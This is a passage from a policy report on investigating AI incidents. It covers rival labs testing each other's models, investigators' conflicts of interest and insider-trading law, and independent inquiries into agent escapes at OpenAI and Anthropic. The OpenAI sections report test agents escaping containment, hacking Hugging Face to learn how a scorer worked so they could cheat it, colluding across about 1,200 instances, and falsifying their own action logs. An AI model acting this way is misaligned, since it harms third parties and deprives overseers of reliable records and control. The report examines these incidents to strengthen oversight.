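Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and both published some results that were favorable to their rival. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models overall, or better. When OpenAI tested whether models invented facts, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

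This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Each company knew the other was testing its models at the same time, and neither risked a suspension. They studied how finished models behaved and did not examine each other's training records. Even so, shortly before they published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI staff had broken its terms. Anthropic said access for safety testing would continue.

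After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic began drafting a shared severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's retests are right. A scale that companies accepted in advance would make it harder for a rival to exaggerate, or for the responsible developer to dismiss a warning. However, the companies drafting the scale all sell access to AI models, so all would benefit from one on which very few bypasses justified taking a model down. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI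 said that "you have to separate the referee from the team players". The companies could reasonably supply the measurements while the government decided what score should trigger a suspension.

### When Chloe's evidence is usable

Chloe would be most useful if officials gave her something to test. She might report that A's model tried to leave its test environment in nine runs out of ten under a given set of instructions. Someone else could repeat the test, whatever B stood to gain from the result. But if she reported that A was careless and should stay offline for two months, officials would have to trust her judgement on the point where B's interest was greatest.

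Whoever repeats the test should not work for another rival. Engineers at B and C might both gain from A's suspension, and might both want to protect a training method that all three companies use. The government's own testers or Dev's nonprofit could repeat the test, since following written steps takes much less skill than devising them.

B should also run the same test on its own model and give officials the results. If B's model tried to escape in eight runs out of ten, officials would know that the problem extended beyond A. If B refused to run the test or share the results, officials should be wary of anything Chloe said about the cause.

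Chloe should see as little of A's confidential material as possible. An official could remove details of A's methods from a log before she saw it, or put her questions to A and pass back only the answers. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement called a clean team, in which a few people see the other side's secrets and temporarily avoid competing work. If the investigation required Chloe to read A's training records, B could agree to keep her off model training for six months. B might not want to lose her for that long, and the records would in any case be safer with the consultant who works for several developers.

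A should see her evidence and have a chance to answer it before officials act. A's engineers might point out an error in the test, or admit the fault and propose a repair. In an emergency, A might have only two hours to respond rather than two weeks, but Anthropic says it did not even get the details of the concern before the deadline.

If waiting two hours would be dangerous, officials could act on Chloe's word alone, provided the step was narrow and ended automatically. They might order A to disable one tool for 48 hours while government testers repeated the test. If the testers could not reproduce the result, A would get its tool back without having to persuade anyone.

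## Market-sensitive information held by investigators

A financial disclosure form lists what an investigator owns on the day she joins, but it does not prevent later trades. Dev, the nonprofit tester, has no shares in any AI company, yet he could bet against A on the evening he learns that officials will suspend its model. Until the announcement, everyone on the team has information that investors would pay for. US insider trading law developed mainly around company staff and their advisers, and applying it to a temporary government team takes several steps.

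### When a finding is material

Information is material in US securities law if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It stays non-public until investors in general can learn it, so a confidential call to 50 hospital directors would not make it public. Early findings often concern events that may never happen, such as a suspension. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of such an event depends on both its probability and its likely size.

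Suppose A is publicly traded and worth $500 billion, and a suspension would cut its value by 10%, or $50 billion. A test result that raises the chance of a suspension from 5% to 25% should then lower A's value by 20% of $50 billion, which is $10 billion, or 2% of its value. The law sets no fixed percentage for materiality, but most investors would want to know about such a result. An unexplained log entry that raised the chance from 5% to 6% would lower A's value by only 0.1% and probably would not be material. A draft report clearing A could be material if investors were expecting a suspension.

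A finding may be material for one company and not for another. If a listed investor worth $400 billion owns a tenth of A, the same test result cuts the value of its stake by $1 billion, or only 0.25% of the investor's value. The result would probably matter more to a cloud provider that depends on A than to a chip maker, and it could move B's shares in either direction, depending on whether investors think B's models share the flaw.

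News about an unlisted developer can also move share prices. Reports in June 2026 that OpenAI might postpone its IPO pushed down the shares of SoftBank, a Japanese investor in the company, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

### How far the flotations have got

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) and started at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). The offer price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the closing price, a 1% fall would cost shareholders about $17.5 billion.

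The shares fell 13% from the opening trade to the close, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows. Swings of that size could easily make the effect of a leaked finding hard to detect.

Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). An employee with $4 million of shares could have sold $400,000 worth and still held far too many to investigate the company without a waiver.

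OpenAI has not gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September it ruled out going public in 2026, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that it was putting safety first. It now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

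Shares in Google's parent and Meta have traded publicly for years. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June. OpenAI is therefore the main American developer whose shares the public cannot buy.

### The duty not to trade

No US statute defines insider trading. Courts developed the offence from the general ban on fraud in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Under the classical theory, a company's insiders commit fraud if they trade its shares on confidential information, because they owe a duty to its shareholders. The theory would cover Ana, who works for A, but not a government engineer who has never worked there.

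The misappropriation theory covers outsiders. The Supreme Court accepted it in 1997 in the case of James O'Hagan, a lawyer who made more than $4.3 million by trading on a takeover that his firm's client was planning. He owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information. To convict an investigator under this theory, prosecutors would have to prove that she:

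- had material, non-public information;
- owed a duty of trust and confidence to whoever it came from;
- traded on it, or tipped off someone who did, without telling that source;
- acted wilfully.

The STOCK Act of 2012 makes explicit that federal employees owe this duty to the US government and its citizens for material non-public information they get through their work. An expert whom an agency formally appoints would normally count as an employee, even if the appointment lasts only two weeks.

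A contractor's duty not to trade would usually have to come from her contract, and a promise of confidentiality may not be enough. In 2009 a Texas judge dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, reasoning that agreeing to keep information confidential was different from agreeing not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. If an agency hired Ana as a contractor, her contract should therefore explicitly ban trading.

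The federal ethics rule on non-public information (5 C.F.R. § 2635.703) is broader because it does not require the information to be material. It covers employees' own financial transactions as well as leaks that help a company. In one of the rule's examples, a Navy employee learns that a small company will win a contract. She may not buy shares in the company or its suppliers before the announcement, or advise friends to do so. By the same reasoning, someone who knew about A's suspension could not sell shares in A's cloud provider, even if the effect on the provider was small.

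### Whether a government plan is property

Prosecutors can also use the wire fraud law and a separate securities fraud law in Title 18, both of which generally require a scheme to obtain property. The leading case on government information concerned David Blaszczak, a consultant who had worked for the agency that runs Medicare. An official there told him about payment cuts in advance, and he passed the information to analysts at a hedge fund, which bet against companies the cuts would hurt.

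In 2018 a jury acquitted the defendants of insider trading under the 1934 Act but convicted them of other offences, including wire fraud. The judge had told jurors that the 1934 Act charges required proof that the official leaked for a personal benefit, and that the Title 18 fraud charges did not. The appeals court in New York upheld the convictions in 2019. The Supreme Court sent the case back after ruling, in a separate case about closed lanes on a bridge, that a government's regulatory power is not property.

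In December 2022 the appeals court reversed most of the convictions by two votes to one. It held that the Medicare agency's plans were not property because the agency's interest in them was regulatory and the leak had cost it no money. The dissenting judge thought the information was property because the agency had a right to keep it to itself.

A plan to suspend A's model on Friday is very similar. Traders would pay a lot for it, but the agency would never sell it. Prosecutors in New York would therefore probably have to rely on the 1934 Act or on commodities law. The ruling does not remove the STOCK Act duty, though a defence lawyer might point out that the Supreme Court also treated the information in O'Hagan's case as property. A's trade secrets are different because they belong to a business. If Ana traded on A's training records, the wire fraud law could still apply, even if the records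 were in the same folder as the suspension plan.

### Officials who traded

Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration, used an internal database to learn about drug decisions before the agency announced them. He traded drug companies' shares through accounts in other people's names, and made profits and avoided losses totaling more than $3.7 million. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2012. Robert Brian Thompson, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, pleaded guilty in 2024 after using confidential supervisory information to trade bank shares, making about $770,000. Both men traded over several years, which gave investigators a pattern to find. A surge expert might make only one trade, which would leave no such pattern.

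The newest cases involve prediction markets, where people trade event contracts, whose value depends on whether a specified event happens (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, 2026). A contract might pay $1 if officials suspend A's model by the end of the month and nothing otherwise. If it costs 8 cents, traders are putting the chance at roughly 8%. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known platforms, have both offered contracts on which company will have the best AI model.

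US derivatives law has traditionally let people trade on non-public information they obtained lawfully, as JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes. For instance, a grain company that knows its own harvest has failed may use that knowledge to trade wheat futures. The "Eddie Murphy rule", named after an actor in the film *Trading Places*, makes an exception by forbidding federal employees to use non-public government information for personal gain in futures, options or swaps, which are contracts whose payments depend on a price or an event.

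The rule's first test in prediction markets is the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier who helped plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. He bet about $33,034 on Polymarket and made $409,881, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 7 December, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

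His lawyers argue that the bets were not swaps and that military secrets are not government property under the wire fraud law (Bloomberg, 2026). The property argument closely resembles the one that succeeded for Blaszczak. The court left the swaps question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

Three appeals courts have split over whether Kalshi's sports contracts are swaps (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). On 4 December the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, finalised rules that put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction (Yang, *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*). The statutory definition of a swap includes contracts on events with a potential economic consequence. Such a consequence is much easier to see in the suspension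 of a leading AI model than in a football result, so an investigator who bet on a suspension would have a weaker defence than a sports bettor that the contract was not a swap.

Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, bet on which words would appear in President Trump's speeches. Fortune (2026) reported that he made $107,500, and that the CFTC ordered him to repay it and pay a $65,000 penalty. He also has to stop trading for three years (Fox Business, *Trump teleprompter operator ordered to pay nearly $173K over Kalshi bets*). Investigators at private firms face the same temptation. A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026).

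### Ana's week

Suppose Ana is a special government employee and learns on Monday that officials will suspend A's model on Friday. A is listed, and besides her unvested shares she has 2,000 that she can sell, worth $50 each. When the news comes out, A's shares fall to $45 and B's rise by 3%. These are five things she might do on Tuesday:

| Action | Gain |
|---|---|
| Sell her 2,000 shares | $10,000 loss avoided |
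| Tip off a colleague who also has 2,000 shares | $10,000 loss avoided by the colleague |
| Buy $100,000 of B's shares | $3,000 |
| Sell 2,000 shares privately, if A has not floated | $10,000 loss avoided |
| Bet $5,000 on a suspension at 8 cents a contract | $57,500 |

The share sale would be insider trading under either theory, because avoiding a loss counts the same as making a profit. Ana would have a defence if she had arranged the sale in a binding plan before she knew about the incident. SEC rules require employees below the top ranks to wait 30 days after adopting such a plan before the first trade. Without such a plan, an ethics official who told her on Tuesday to sell her shares to end her conflict of interest would be telling her to break the law. The agency has to deal with an expert's shares before her first technical briefing, or leave her holding them and keep her off the case.

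**The tip** is harder to prosecute. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Ana is liable only if she leaked the information for a personal benefit, and her colleague only if he knew or should have known that she was breaking her duty. In 2016 the court confirmed that a gift of information to a relative or friend who trades on it counts as such a benefit. Prosecutors would have a good case if the colleague was a close friend, but they might have none if Ana let the news slip to someone she barely knew. Even then, an unauthorised disclosure could still break the ethics rule.

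Trading B's shares instead of A's would not protect her. The misappropriation theory depends on her duty to the government, so it covers trades in any company for which the information is material. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, who worked for a drug company, liable for buying options in a similar company after learning that his own was about to be taken over. But the SEC would have to show that A's suspension was important to B's investors, and a 3% rise might have had other causes.

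**The private sale** is covered because US securities fraud law also applies to unlisted shares. The SEC used that law against Stiefel Laboratories, a private company it accused of buying back shares from its staff at prices the company knew were too low. A buyer of Ana's shares might sign a letter accepting that she knew things he did not. That could weaken his claim against her, but it would not release her from her duty to the government. OpenAI staff are in this position for as long as they can sell only privately.

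**The bet** would earn Ana by far the most for the least money, and she would not need to own any shares. If the contract is a swap, the Eddie Murphy rule forbids it. Because A is listed and the suspension would affect its finances, the contract might also be a "security-based swap" and fall under ordinary insider trading law. The ethics rule applies either way. However, an obscure contract may have so few buyers that a $5,000 bet would push up the price and draw attention. Reports of unusual trading in the Maduro contracts appeared shortly after the raid.

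### British and European rules

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept in its own version after Brexit, bars people who have inside information from trading or from disclosing it outside their normal duties, and no proof of a breach of duty is needed. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would be likely to move a price significantly. Ana's tip would be easier to punish under this rule because nobody would have to show that she benefited. The regulation would also prohibit her from cancelling an order to buy A's shares, whereas in the United States she could generally decide not to buy.

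The rules cover shares that trade on European or British venues, wherever the trader is. They would not cover a private sale of OpenAI shares. In Britain some bets fall under gambling law instead. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people, including former Conservative Party officials, with offences over bets on the date of the 2024 general election.

### Lists, clearance and closing times

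An insider list records who received market-sensitive information and when. European and British rules require listed companies and their advisers to keep one, and an investigation team could do the same in a few minutes a day. If someone bet heavily against A on Wednesday, officials could compare the trading records with the list. The list would help less if the bet came from an anonymous cryptocurrency account or an investigator's friend.

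A restricted list names companies whose shares the team may not trade. If a developer were added only when an investigation began, anyone who saw the list could guess why, so an agency should permanently list all frontier developers and their main investors, suppliers and hosts. Pre-clearance, which the SEC requires of its own staff, means asking permission before each trade. It may take a day, the official who decides needs to know about the investigation, and a refusal can itself hint at the investigation.

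A complete ban would be simpler for a team that exists for a few weeks, and it would take almost no time to administer because nobody would have to consider individual requests. Team members would agree not to trade any AI-related shares, or bet on anything to do with AI or the investigation, until two days after publication. Permanent staff could not reasonably accept such a broad ban for years.

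Limiting the number of people who know has a more serious drawback, because those left out might include the one who would have recognised the fault. It does make a leak less likely. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with ten people and 26% with 60. An agency can exclude fewer experts by separating the technical work from the decision. Engineers need the logs, but most of them do not need to know the date of the suspension.

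Officials can also time an announcement for after the stock market closes, which gives investors a night or a weekend to read it. The letter suspending Fable 5 arrived after the close on a Friday, though no public evidence shows that officials chose the time for this reason. But if a team finished its work at 10 a.m. and waited for the 4 p.m. close, a dangerous agent could run for another six hours. Exchanges can avoid this delay by halting trading in a company's shares while important news comes out. The SEC can also suspend trading for up to ten business days, but neither measure would stop bets on an offshore prediction market.

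### Warning the public early

Insider trading law forbids people to profit from secret information, but it does not require the government to keep its findings secret. Once officials publish a finding and investors have had time to absorb it, people can generally trade on it. An early public warning therefore shortens the time in which insiders can profit, as well as protecting the victims of a runaway agent.

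Early findings are often wrong. If officials wrongly blamed Anthropic's training and its shares fell 5%, the company would lose $75 billion in market value, based on the November offer valuation. The price might recover after a correction, but people who had already sold would not get their money back. Repeated false alarms would also make hospitals and banks slower to act on the next warning.

British officials faced a similar problem in September 2007, when the Bank of England agreed to lend to Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that was running out of cash. The authorities had planned to announce the loan the following Monday, but the BBC reported it on the Thursday evening. The next day, customers queued to withdraw their savings, and Northern Rock's shares fell by almost a third. Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor, told Parliament that EU market abuse rules had prevented him from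 lending secretly. The European Commission disputed his reading.

EU law lets banks delay disclosing inside information to protect the financial system, if their regulator agrees. AI developers can use only the ordinary exemption, which lets a listed company delay if early disclosure would harm its legitimate interests, the delay would not mislead the public, and the company can keep the information confidential. In the United States, a listed company generally has four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. The Attorney General can extend this deadline if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so it may not cover an agent that escaped from A and damaged only other firms.

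Officials can publish what they know without naming a cause. On Monday they could announce that A's agents had entered other companies' systems, list the signs of an intrusion, and promise another statement at a fixed time. Investors would still sell A's shares, but they would all have the same facts. A government might have a good reason to keep the rest secret until Friday, such as giving hospitals time to switch to another model or stopping attackers from copying the method. Protecting A's share price would not be a good reason, because people who bought the shares between Monday and Friday would pay too much for them.

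## An outside inquiry on the developer's terms: OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and spent days breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and went to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. They were in much the same position as Dev, the tester whose organisation needs access to A's models.

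### The terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt set out their terms in detail in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They published on 26 August.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which dated back to May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI itself described both at a security conference that summer. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, an online commentary, says that an even more capable model hacked OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July, and calls this "far scarier and more serious" than what came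 before.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs.

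The seventh question was fair, because an estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But the inquiry was weaker because the investigators could blame the test without being able to examine the training, which was OpenAI's own work. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with each other in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted each other's requests. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because it was out of scope.

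OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they state that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One redaction they mention concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' written reasoning. Their private version had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. They also made changes to emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

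### METR's proposal and what it got

METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one on 28 July, the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted developers to log every case of serious misbehaviour by agents and have the worst ones investigated in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had documented 44 incidents across the industry that May, so it expected more than one such inquiry.

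| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| See complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them only after a third visit |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Out of scope |
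| Take weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

METR had accepted that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, and that is largely what it carried out. Most of what the inquiry lacked was needed to find the cause. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model either, because it had locked the model away after the incident. That was a sensible precaution against another escape, but it also stopped anyone from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

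### What the inquiry established

In its first public account, in July, OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. A company that believed the first explanation might only hide its answers better, which would do little about agents trying to deceive the scorer.

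The inquiry also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board after the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part, even though they recognised that joining in was outside their assigned tasks.

At least 20% of the sampled agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones. The logs were therefore less reliable than an investigator would hope, even if nobody at OpenAI had altered them.

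OpenAI's August report drew partly on the inquiry, so readers cannot always tell whether OpenAI or the investigators established a particular fact. The investigators did not see the report before OpenAI published it, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their most distinctive contribution was to check whether OpenAI had given them the relevant records, which the company could not credibly have done itself.

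The investigators at first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. They concluded that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They still had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

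### AI models as research assistants

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worried that its summaries made the agents look more honest, or better coordinated, than they were. They caught several errors late and expected that others remained. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it.

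A model from another company would have avoided this overlap, but OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, for the same reasons that A would not want Chloe to read its training records. The investigators say an inquiry like this would have been infeasible in the time they had without any AI help. They could check some of the summaries by hand, so the findings that rest on simple counts are probably more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were trying to do.

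### Dev's conflict

METR says it is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, frontier developers' employees. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. It does use free access to companies' models, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits during the inquiry.

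METR's reliance on OpenAI for transcripts, which it could not have bought from anyone else, was probably a bigger problem than the $400,000 in credits. METR could have paid for the computing itself. Its *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments raised over six months, and $400,000 is less than 0.6% of that.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a footnote, writing that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

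This conflict of interest involves no shares, salary or job offer, so section 208 may miss it. It is also hard to condemn, because the second motive is public-spirited. Suppose Dev has to choose between a blunt sentence about A's carelessness and a tactful one. He thinks the blunt sentence would do 5 units of good by informing the public, and that an inquiry into A's next incident would do 100. If the blunt sentence lowers his chance of being invited back from 80% to 70%, the expected loss is 10 units, so Dev would choose the tactful sentence even if he cared only about safety. If he had a legal right to investigate the next incident, being blunt would not reduce his chance of doing so.

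This calculation leaves out the effect on readers' trust. Once readers know that investigators sometimes soften their wording, they trust the mild passages less, including those that are mild because the company did well. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. Both judgements may be right, but a reader cannot tell whether the investigators would have used the same words about a company they never expected to work with again. The footnote has the same weakness that Cain and his colleagues found in other disclosures, because readers learn of a bias but not how much to adjust for it.

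Dev might also have friends at A. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes this statement and argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. Like a ban on shareholders, such a rule could leave too few experts.

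### Whether permission is compatible with independence

SE Gyges's main objection to METR's work at Anthropic, that METR has no power the company cannot take away, applies equally to OpenAI. A company that chooses the dates, agrees the questions and edits the text can call the result independent while keeping its worst problems out of view. It can also decline to invite the same people again without giving a reason. On this argument, a narrow inquiry may even do harm, because the public could mistake it for a full one and stop asking for more.

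Wijk and colleagues reply that bringing outsiders in early is very valuable. They were on OpenAI's premises less than three weeks after the attack, while its own investigation was still open. They also stress that OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. Without them, the public would have depended much more heavily on OpenAI's account of its own agents.

OpenAI was flexible about the evidence but not about the scope. It increased the number of transcripts more than fourfold and let the investigators stay longer, but the dates and the seven questions stayed the same. The investigators could therefore become much more certain about what happened between 7 and 13 July, but not about why OpenAI's training had produced such agents.

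The report was critical enough to embarrass OpenAI, but the relationship continued after it was published. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, in which METR and Redwood found new vulnerabilities. By then OpenAI had dismissed METR's technical contact for the inquiry, though the reasons are disputed. One continued relationship does not prove that blunt reports are safe to write, especially since the investigators admit they were careful.

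The best defence of the inquiry is that it reported its own limits, so readers can see which questions OpenAI excluded and ask them elsewhere. An official deciding whether to let a model back on the market should treat the inquiry as good evidence about the agents' behaviour but almost no evidence about the repair.

### The inquiry at Anthropic

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had got into real companies' systems during hacking exercises because a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it planned an independent review with METR.

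Preparing for that review had already led Anthropic to a fourth incident, from January. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff found the incident in a set that their first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had behaved recklessly. When its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, the model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. The July explanation closely resembles the earlier example of a company that calls an escape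 a misconfiguration and overlooks the training. Anthropic corrected its own mistake before METR had reported, which counts in favour of using its staff. But an official who relied on the July explanation would have had the wrong diagnosis for weeks.

The September agreement with Anthropic gave METR more access than it had at OpenAI. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. METR had eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary, but it kept the right to refuse an extension.

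METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on the four incidents. The list also omits the Hugging Face report, so this is weak evidence that none had appeared. METR had by then published other work on Anthropic, which shows how its terms varied:

- **A review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risks, 20 October.** Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It made no redactions. The authors worked only from the company's internal version of the document.
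- **An assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, 5 November.** Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.
- **A review of Anthropic's assessment of risks from automated research, also 5 November.** In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

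Anthropic had promised better terms in October, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says that the team has six members and quotes the company as giving up its veto. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The redaction right in the November assessment is broader than this. METR may have agreed to that work earlier, but readers should check the terms of each report rather than rely on the general announcement.

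Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. On a strict reading, a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its laptops and with its data is not operationally independent. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place their own examiners inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot make the examiners leave.

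Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, raises a different concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of AI risk is too immature for outsiders to certify companies as safe based on private judgement. There are no settled methods to check a company against, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. In the November assessment, for example, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the public could not judge whether METR had chosen the right one.

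### The attorneys general

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, telling it to preserve all potentially relevant records (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Their list covered earlier intrusions, safety procedures, staff complaints and OpenAI's internal investigation. METR's agreement excluded much of this material. The attorneys general warned that courts could penalise OpenAI if it failed to preserve the records. They also demanded that the company not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop the kind of test that had led to the intrusion.

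Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), dated 24 August, says the state wants to know whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer protection laws. OpenAI can challenge a subpoena in court, but it cannot simply decline one as it could have declined METR's request.

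This route has its own weaknesses. Alabama announced its subpoena almost four weeks after METR's team first arrived at OpenAI, and the documents would come even later. A consumer protection case is meant to establish whether a company broke the law, which may not require finding out why its model behaved as it did. The attorneys general do not need OpenAI's goodwill, but they hold elected office and had already accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" before seeing its records. They might find it awkward to conclude later that the failure was an understandable mistake.

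Even if Alabama obtained every transcript, its lawyers would need someone to read them. They could hire Dev, who would then have access to OpenAI's records whether or not the company liked his conclusions. But his nonprofit would still need OpenAI's permission to test the company's next model.

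## Terms of cooperation agreed before an incident

METR's team and OpenAI agreed on their terms more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then OpenAI had some idea of what its records contained and which questions would embarrass it. If developers and officials settled such terms in advance, they would decide on scope, access and publication before anyone knew whom the findings would hurt.

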